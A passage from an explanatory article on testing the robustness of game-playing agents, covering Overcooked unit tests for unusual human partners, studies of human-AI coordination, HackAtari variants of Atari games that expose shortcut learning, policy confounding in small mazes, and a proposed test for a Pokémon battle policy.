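PokaiTrainer later accepted private challenges from 13 people, who could also give it a team to play. It won 39 of 52 matches with the 12 teams they supplied, 7 of which had a combination of six Pokémon that was absent from its self-play collection. This suggests that it could play at least some unfamiliar teams well. But the challengers' ratings are unknown, and two people played more than half of the 83 matches. Against the more frequent challenger, the agent won 27 of the first 36 games and 21 of the next 36. Against the other, its wins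 rose from 10 in 17 games to 12 in 17. These are too few games to show clearly whether either person had learned to exploit the agent.

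## Overcooked: tests for unusual partners and situations

In Overcooked, the unfamiliar player is a partner instead of an opponent. Two players control chefs in a small kitchen and share one score. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game in which players make only onion soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each timestep, a player can move in one of four directions, stay put or interact with whatever is in front of them. The chefs can't walk through each other, so a partner in the wrong place can hold up all the work.

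### Wrong expectations about a partner

A partner's mistake can do more harm than an opponent's. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, a policy chooses the option with the highest guaranteed score, 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it chooses an option worth 8 because it expects the partner to play their part, but the partner does something else and both get 1. A competitive policy is protected from the other player's mistakes only if it plans for the worst case, which a policy tuned to particular opponents, such as always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors, does not do.

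In one kitchen, a soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the human to add the onion while the program delivers the soup. But the human is close to the dishes and goes to get one. A program that expects the human to follow the fastest plan keeps heading for a dish too, and the team wastes time. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives a simpler case. A program that has practised only with a copy of itself may expect onions from the right, and may not react properly when a person brings them from the left.

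Carroll and colleagues found that programs trained through self-play scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but much worse when paired with a model trained to imitate recorded human games. Programs that had practised with a separate imitation model scored higher than the self-play programs with the first model and, in most kitchens, with real people.

A policy that has practiced with a human clone can still make false assumptions, and its average reward can hide them. Suppose it earns 200 points in an ordinary game but none when its partner leaves the keyboard. If partners leave in one game in 100, its average is still 198, and an evaluation in which they never leave won't reveal the weakness at all.

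### Turning a situation into a test

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) adapted unit tests from software engineering, which run a piece of code on a chosen input and check the result. The researchers listed unusual things that a partner might do in Overcooked and unusual states that a kitchen might be in. They turned each into a specific starting position, decided what any sensible player would do there, and set a time limit. The agent passes if it does the sensible thing in time.

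The suite has ten kinds of test in three categories. In one category, state tests, the right action hardly depends on the partner. In one such test, the partner is already holding a dish and a pot needs an onion. The agent is in the best position to get the onion, and passes if it puts one in the pot. Other state tests leave a finished soup on a counter, clutter the counters with objects, or start the agent with the wrong object in its hands.

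In partner tests, the right action depends on how the partner behaves. In one test, the partner is carrying a soup and insists on delivering it, but the agent is blocking the way. The agent passes if it moves aside. In another, the partner blocks the dispenser for an object the agent needs, and the agent has to take one from a counter instead.

Memory tests also depend on the partner, but the agent has to notice a pattern in the partner's behavior over time. In one test, a soup is ready to collect and the partner stands still throughout. The agent passes if it collects and delivers the soup itself. At any single moment, a partner who has left the keyboard looks the same as one who is pausing to think, so the agent needs to remember that the partner hasn't moved. In the other test, the partner acts at random.

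Knott and colleagues made several versions of each situation, with the players and objects in slightly different places, because such details can change what a learned policy does. The score is the average pass rate over 50 trials. They also watched trained agents play and played with them in deliberately odd ways to find more cases. They dropped situations with no clear right answer. For example, if the partner in the onion test were holding nothing, fetching either an onion or a dish could be sensible.

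### Checking that the tests are passable

A test that no agent can pass might be unfair, so Knott and colleagues tried the suite on a hand-designed planner, which lists the jobs, chooses one and works out a route. They call it a theory-of-mind model because it can account for what its partner seems to be doing. One version used the most capable settings. Another used settings fitted to human games and paused often, because people can't press keys at every timestep. The table also shows clones of human players.

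| Agent | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | – |
| Planner, fitted to human games | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Clone of human players | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The tests were possible to pass, but none of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The table also shows that average reward can miss large differences between agents. The fitted planner earned only about 8% more than the clone but passed almost four times as many state tests.

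The memory tests are harder to interpret. The capable planner passed 75% of them, although it has no memory apart from a rule that makes it move at random when it gets stuck. A planner that always does the most useful job available may deliver the soup without detecting that its partner has stopped. Passing therefore shows that the agent can cope with an inactive partner, but not that it has detected one.

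### Three attempts to make agents more robust

The researchers used the suite to compare three changes to training. The first replaced the cloned partner with the planner, which behaves sensibly even in positions that people rarely reach. The second used a population of partners instead of one. The third, diverse starts, began each training game from a position taken from a game between two people.

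They tested these changes in four new kitchens, because they had developed the method on older kitchens and might have fitted it too closely to those. Bottleneck has a corridor that only one chef can pass through at a time, and Room is a large open space. Center Objects has objects in the middle, and Center Pots has pots there. After removing games with poor engagement, they had 28 to 31 human games per kitchen. They trained each kind of agent five times and also measured its average reward with 20 partners it hadn't trained with, 10 clones and 10 planners.

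| Change to training | Test scores | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse starts | Mostly higher | Unchanged with cloned training partners, lower with planners |
| One planner instead of one clone | Higher on state tests, similar or lower on others | About the same |
| 20 clones instead of one | Higher | Higher |
| 20 planners instead of one | Similar or lower | Similar or lower |
| 10 clones and 10 planners instead of 20 clones | About the same | Higher |

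The mixed population gave the best overall results. A population of planners alone did badly, perhaps because the planners differed so much that the agent couldn't learn to work with all of them. Results improved slowly as that population grew, up to 500 planners. Starting from human positions removed the planner's advantage over the clone on state tests, so both changes may have fixed the same weaknesses.

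These are averages over four kitchens, and some results varied between kitchens. With planners as training partners, diverse starts lowered the partner-test score in Center Pots. The mixed population's gain in average reward came entirely from Bottleneck. The full paper links the drop in reward under diverse starts to planner partners, but a shorter conference version by Knott and colleagues links it to populations of 20. The evidence that the two measures can disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular training method.

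### Why test scores and average reward disagree

Average reward weights each situation by how often it comes up with the chosen partners, as p(o, c) does in the formula for J(π). The tests deliberately give rare situations a large weight. Suppose a fragile policy earns 200 points in ordinary games and 0 in unusual ones, while a robust policy earns 190 and 150. The robust policy has the higher average only if more than 6.25% of games are unusual. Below that, average reward favours the fragile policy.

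Training with the mixed population probably led to a higher average reward because the evaluation partners were also half clones and half planners. The higher reward doesn't show that human players are split the same way. A developer needs both the average reward and the test results, because a policy could pass every test and still be slow in ordinary games.

### Objections to hand-written tests

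Designers can write tests only for situations they think of, and they may choose ones that suit their own ideas of good play. Knott and colleagues use trained agents to find more cases and leave out those where the right action is debatable. This helps, but people still choose which tests to include. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the selection more systematic. It runs a varied set of policies on candidate cases and keeps the solvable ones that many of the policies fail. Because the method selects cases for difficulty, it doesn't show how often they occur in real games.

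Another objection is that a failed test may describe something no partner would ever do. Knott and colleagues reply that rare situations occur once enough people use a system, and that people change their behaviour in response to it. They had also tried testing agents with real people, but differences between players made the results too noisy without a very large sample. A person can easily produce some of their cases. For *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) played with the agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demo and put dishes on several counters in the simplest kitchen. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down an onion. This shows that the weakness is real, but not how often ordinary players would expose it.

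An automatic search for difficult partners has a similar problem, because the most difficult partner is one who sabotages the game, for example by blocking the delivery counter. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, limit the search to partners that a model of cooperative play can produce. They look for the partner with the greatest regret,

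regret = V(partner, partner) − V(partner, policy),

where V is the average return of a pair. If a partner earns 160 points with a copy of itself but 40 with the policy, the regret is 120, and the policy has something to learn. A saboteur earns nothing with its own copy, so its regret can't be above zero.

In a study with 40 people, the resulting agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method in a kitchen with two possible ingredients. In a simpler kitchen, the difference was not significant. The search does not favor partners who never touch the keyboard, because such a partner also earns nothing when paired with a copy of itself. Real people do walk away, but a hand-written test easily covers that case.

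Knott and colleagues acknowledge that passing every known test doesn't rule out unknown failures. They consider a test suite never finished and want developers to add tests for new failures as they find them. They claim only that tests improve on average reward, which covers an edge case only if it happens to come up. They say researchers should look for better measures once agents routinely score well on the tests.

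### New partners and new kitchens since 2025

The 65% ceiling applies to agents from 2021. Later studies have mostly measured scores and ratings with new partners instead of pass rates on edge cases, so they don't show how newer agents would perform on the same suite. But they support the idea that unfamiliar positions cause many failures.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per kitchen through self-play, then paired each with the others. They repeated this with training games that started from positions different agents had reached while playing together. Each agent still trained only with itself.

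| Kitchen | Normal starts: own copy | Normal starts: other agents | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Gessler and colleagues' study, varied starting positions roughly doubled agents' scores with other agents in two kitchens. Part of the gain in Coordination Ring came from better play in general, since agents also scored higher with copies of themselves. Varied starting positions did not raise average reward in Knott and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Knott and colleagues took their positions from games between people, while Gessler and colleagues took theirs from the same kinds of pairing that they later tested.

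Knott and colleagues had also suggested varying the kitchens. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents through self-play in a vast number of computer-generated kitchens, then had 80 people play with them in two kitchens the agents had not trained in. The agents scored higher with people than agents that had trained with varied partners in those two kitchens, but lower than E3T, a method that trains in the test kitchen with a partly random partner. People still rated them as better partners than E3T and collided with them less. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents adapted to people even when the person's plan was poor, which would be pleasant for the player but lower the score.

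They had also tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners, without success. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination work by also training the agent to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. Playing with 73 new people in two unfamiliar kitchens, the agent had the highest average score of six methods, even though four of the others had trained in those kitchens. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. But the comparison did not include E3T, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of partners and kitchens in training still limits the agent.

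Each person played one short game with each method. If one game in 100 contained a particular edge case, there would be a 48% chance that none of an agent's 73 games included it. A study of this size can show that people generally do better with one agent than another, but it can easily miss the failures that unit tests look for.

Other studies with people support this but don't settle which method is best. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports scores 22% to 47% higher than HiPT, an earlier method. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 people and found that scores were generally lower than when programs played together, which it attributes to differences in the players' experience. Scores can also miss changes in behaviour. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people working with a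 program tended to take over deliveries and leave the onions to it, with no visible effect on the team's score.

Tests with new people are also hard to repeat exactly. *Moving Out* (2025), a study of collaboration on physical tasks, offers a substitute. It splits recordings of people into two groups, trains a model on each and has the two models work together. Any researcher can repeat this test, but the models may not show rare behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

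The largest recent gains have come from tests without people. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues had large language models write policies as computer code. The models had two hours per attempt and could practice only against their own policies. The tests used OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game by Gessler and colleagues that hides some information from each player. In one kitchen where partners must settle on a convention during play, policies from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172 points when paired, compared with 6 for the best of four earlier methods. The language models also beat those methods in the other five kitchens.

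But the partners were other programs, and policies written by language models may work well together partly because the models learned from similar text. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people. They came somewhat closer to human play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, by giving the models a written guide to conventions that human players use. Paired with a bot that follows those conventions, Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 out of 25 without the guide and 20.25 with it, close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together.

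## Atari: small game changes that expose false assumptions

Atari researchers test a trained agent by changing one detail of the game and checking whether the agent still plays well. If it doesn't, it may have been relying on something that only happened to be true in training. The same test can be used for Pokémon, although Atari agents usually learn by playing, without any human records, so outdated records are not the issue there.

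The games come from the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play the original games.

### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points, so the final margin runs from −21 to 21. The agent controls the right paddle. The game controls the left one, moving it up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below it, so it is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent could learn to follow either the ball or the opponent's paddle and do well.

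Watching the agent play normal Pong doesn't reveal which it has learned, and neither do importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect a network's decision. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) point out in *HackAtari* that the maps for Pong highlight the ball and both paddles. The maps don't show how the agent uses each object, even though these seem like sensible objects to attend to.

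HackAtari is a tool that alters Atari games by changing values in the console's memory while a game runs, since the games' source code isn't public. In its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes after returning the ball and stays still until the agent hits the ball. Because the ball stays visible throughout, an agent that follows it should play as well as before, while one that follows the opponent's paddle should go to the wrong height and miss.

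Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. The agents averaged 16.0 in normal Pong and −12.6 against the lazy enemy. Agents trained against the lazy enemy from the start averaged 18.1, so the altered game is no harder to learn.

The collapse is strong evidence that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle, but they had rarely seen it so far from the ball, and a network may play badly whenever the picture is unfamiliar. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could freeze the paddle at several heights and record where the agent goes. An agent that follows the paddle should end up too high when the paddle is frozen above the ball and too low when it is frozen below, a pattern that general confusion would not produce.

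### Simplified games for agents and people

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used HackAtari to test agents on 32 variants of 17 games. All the agents had trained only on the original games, with a standard training length of 200 million frames, or about 930 hours of play at 60 frames per second. Six kinds of agent saw only the screen. Of these, DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN estimate the value of each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. Several object-centric agents instead received the objects' positions or a simplified picture of them.

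The researchers also recruited people to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played a variant for 15. After exclusions, 128 people remained, eight or nine per game. The table gives typical scores in the original game and the variant.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
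| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player's boxer turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

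People did better on 13 of the 15 variants they played and worse on two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Every kind of agent did worse on average across the full set of variants. IMPALA held up best among the agents that saw only the screen, and its average was still above that of expert human players. But it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variants that people played.

The object-centric agents coped well with colour changes, as expected. One that saw the objects as plain shapes scored 96 in Boxing with either colour. But most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops. SCoBots, which use decision trees based on the objects, lost the least overall, about 20%.

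To compare games with different scoring, the researchers first subtract the score of a player who presses buttons at random. The performance change is

PC = [(M_variant − R_variant) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|,

where M is the agent's score and R the random player's. In Pong, the random player scores −20.6 in both versions. PPO's margin over it fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. IMPALA's change was −10%. People's was +55%, although they gained only three points, because they had started barely above the random player.

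These results show that the agents can fail badly after changes that people handle easily, but not how often this happens, since the researchers chose the 15 variants partly because most agents did worse on them. Everyone also played the variant last, so some of the human improvement may come from practice. A group that played the original game twice would have shown how much.

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss of 7% for PPO agents that see the screen, using a different selection of HackAtari variants. It also measures the loss differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the size of the drop depends a lot on which changes a researcher picks.

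### Why an easier game is a better test

If a researcher speeds up the opponent in Pong and the agent loses, the agent may have relied on the old speed, or the game may have become too hard. Stopping the cars in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, rules out difficulty as an explanation, because a player who understands the goal can then walk across. With the cars stopped, PPO's score falls from 31 crossings to 8.

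Even when a change makes the game easier, a drop in score doesn't show which assumption failed. Moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, but it is unclear what DQN was using the shields for.

Derstroff and colleagues tested a more specific suspicion, that agents learn a separate response for each place on the screen. They shifted the whole picture without changing how the objects were arranged. Agents that saw the screen lost 88% of their performance. An agent that received each object's distance from the edges of the screen lost 50%. The same kind of network lost only about 1% when it received distances from the player's character, which the shift leaves unchanged. Since the last two agents differed only in how they received positions, the result suggests that relying on screen position caused the loss.

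### Variants that change more than one thing

Some HackAtari variants change more than their names suggest. One replaces Asterix, the character the player controls, with Obelix. The random player's score rises from 219 to 2,063, so the new character must also make points easier to earn. PPO's score falls by 35%, but its margin over the random player falls by 58%. IMPALA's score rises from 3,543 to 240,218. These scores therefore don't isolate how the agents respond to the character's appearance.

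The Bank Heist variant replaces two banks with police cars and changes the reward for a robbery. All five kinds of screen-only agent tested on it scored 0, but the game had become more dangerous, and people didn't improve either. This makes the variant a poor test of a particular assumption.

A less obvious problem in Freeway is that HackAtari's "stop all cars" setting also moves some of the cars to fixed positions. PPO averages 8 crossings with this setting but 39 with another, called "stop all cars edge". IMPALA averages 35 with the first and 11 with the second. An agent's result therefore depends heavily on where the cars stop, and a researcher who tried only one setting could draw the wrong conclusion about either agent.

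Training new agents on the variant helps interpret a drop in scores. In the 2024 study, PPO agents scored 2,312 in the original Ms. Pac-Man maze and 456 in a new one. Agents trained in the new maze scored 2,228 there, so it was about as easy to learn as the original. This comparison is useful because people in the 2025 study also did worse in a new maze, possibly because they were tired.

The same check had a different result in Kangaroo, where the player must climb to a baby kangaroo and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, PPO's score dropped from 1,838 to 0, but agents trained without them also scored 0. People reached 12,200 on this variant, so it is solvable. PPO had apparently never found the reward for reaching the baby. The original agents' score of 0 therefore shows that they hadn't learned to finish the level, but not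 that the missing enemies confused them.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Newly trained PPO agents still did worse on most of the changes tested in 15 games. *JAXtari* warns that a change may alter the goal, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommends reporting changes to appearance, game mechanics and rewards separately. Editing the rules directly makes it easier to change one thing at a time, but researchers still have to check what else each change affects.

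### Policy confounding

In Pong, the misleading pattern comes from the game's programming, which keeps the opponent's paddle near the ball. An agent's own habits can also create a misleading pattern, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. As an agent settles on one way of playing, it visits fewer situations, and previously irrelevant features can start to predict the reward.

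One example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. A green or purple signal tells the agent which of two goals to reach. The agent sees the signal only at the start, but it can remember what it has seen. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

A trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest path to the goal. The two paths don't overlap, so the agent's position reveals which signal it saw. It can forget the colour and still choose correctly every time, as long as it stays on its usual path.

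In causal terms, the problem is the difference between observing where the agent goes and intervening to put it there. Under the usual policy, the agent reaches the green goal only after seeing a green signal, so its position there predicts a reward of +1. If a researcher places the agent there regardless of the signal, and the colours are equally likely, it earns +1 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0.

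To test this, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide between the upper and lower paths. The goals and rewards stay the same, and the agent could have reached the same positions in the original maze. At first, PPO agents improved both with and without the ice. Once they had settled on their usual paths, they forgot how to use the signal elsewhere, and their results on the ice got worse.

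DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, kept doing well on the ice when the store held 100,000 steps. When the store held only the latest 10,000, DQN also got worse, because the data no longer included its early wandering. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but didn't solve the problem in another environment, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

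A drop in reward could still have another cause, so Suau and colleagues also examined the agent's choices directly. They switched the signal from green to purple in the agent's record of recent observations, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much its action probabilities changed at each position. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong effect at the top right, where the agent must choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, it had almost no effect there but a strong one at the start, as expected under policy confounding.

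These are tiny mazes, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic games. Records of human games can contain similar patterns, but those come from the players' habits. If the recorded players nearly always use a certain Pokémon with the same teammates, a policy may act as if those teammates are present whenever that Pokémon appears, even though the rules allow many other teams.

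### Testing one assumption at a time

The Atari and maze experiments suggest a procedure for testing a suspected false assumption.

1. **State the assumption and the action it predicts.** "The agent uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball" predicts that it will go to the wrong height when the paddle freezes. "The agent doesn't understand Pong" predicts nothing so specific.
2. **Change only the feature that carries the assumption.** In Pong, this means changing the opponent's movement and leaving the ball visible.
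3. **Keep the task solvable.** A person, a scripted player or an agent trained on the altered game should be able to do well. If possible, the change should make the game easier.
4. **Run a matched control.** This is a second game that is just as unfamiliar but doesn't contradict the assumption. Recolouring the opponent's paddle would be one control for Pong. If the agent fails there too, unfamiliar pictures may be the problem.
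5. **Check the actions before the score.** The agent should make the particular mistake that the assumption predicts. A lower score alone could have many causes.

### An invented Pokémon test

Suppose a developer suspects that a policy trained on human battles links a common lead, the first Pokémon a player sends out, with a Ground-type teammate. Electric attacks don't affect Ground types, so a policy that predicts a switch to one will pass over its Electric attack for a weaker move that works against the whole team. This is sensible early in a battle if most teams with that lead have a Ground type, but it is a mistake once the opponent has revealed all six Pokémon and none is a Ground type.

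The developer therefore starts the test after all six Pokémon have appeared, with the common lead on the field. The Electric attack is the best move unless the opponent can switch to a Ground type. The developer prepares four versions of the battle, varying whether the common lead or a teammate came out first and whether the team includes a Ground type. The percentages show how often the policy would choose the Electric attack under each explanation.

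| First Pokémon out | Ground type on the team | If the policy uses the team it has seen | If it relies on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common lead | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| Common lead | No | 90% | 10% |
| Teammate | Yes | 10% | 90% |
| Teammate | No | 90% | 90% |

Ordinary battles mostly resemble the first row, where both explanations predict the same choice. The most useful comparison is between the two versions without a Ground type, which have the same teams and current position and differ only in the order in which the Pokémon appeared. If the policy attacks 10% of the time after the common lead and 90% after the teammate, it is relying on the lead.

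If it attacks only 10% of the time in both, the lead isn't the explanation. The policy may respond poorly to the unusual team, or it may not retain which Pokémon it has seen. The second is plausible for Metamon because its input on each turn describes only the opponent's active Pokémon.

Replacing the Ground type can also make the policy's Electric Pokémon safer. Many Ground types know Earthquake, which is very effective against Electric Pokémon. If the replacement doesn't know it, the policy may have a good reason to play differently. The developer can reduce this problem by giving the replacement Earthquake too. Comparing the two orders of appearance avoids the problem, since both use the same team.

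To create the battles, the developer can script the early turns on a private Showdown server so that every version reaches the same position with the same health and remaining moves. The policy then takes over, and the developer can read its action probabilities directly instead of playing hundreds of games to estimate them for one position. But any single position may be unusual, so the test should cover many positions and several teams. These battles must also stay out of the training data, unlike the unusual games that Metamon trains on.

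A failure here, as in Overcooked's tests for unusual partners, doesn't show how much the mistake matters in ordinary play. That depends on how often current players use the common lead without a Ground type.
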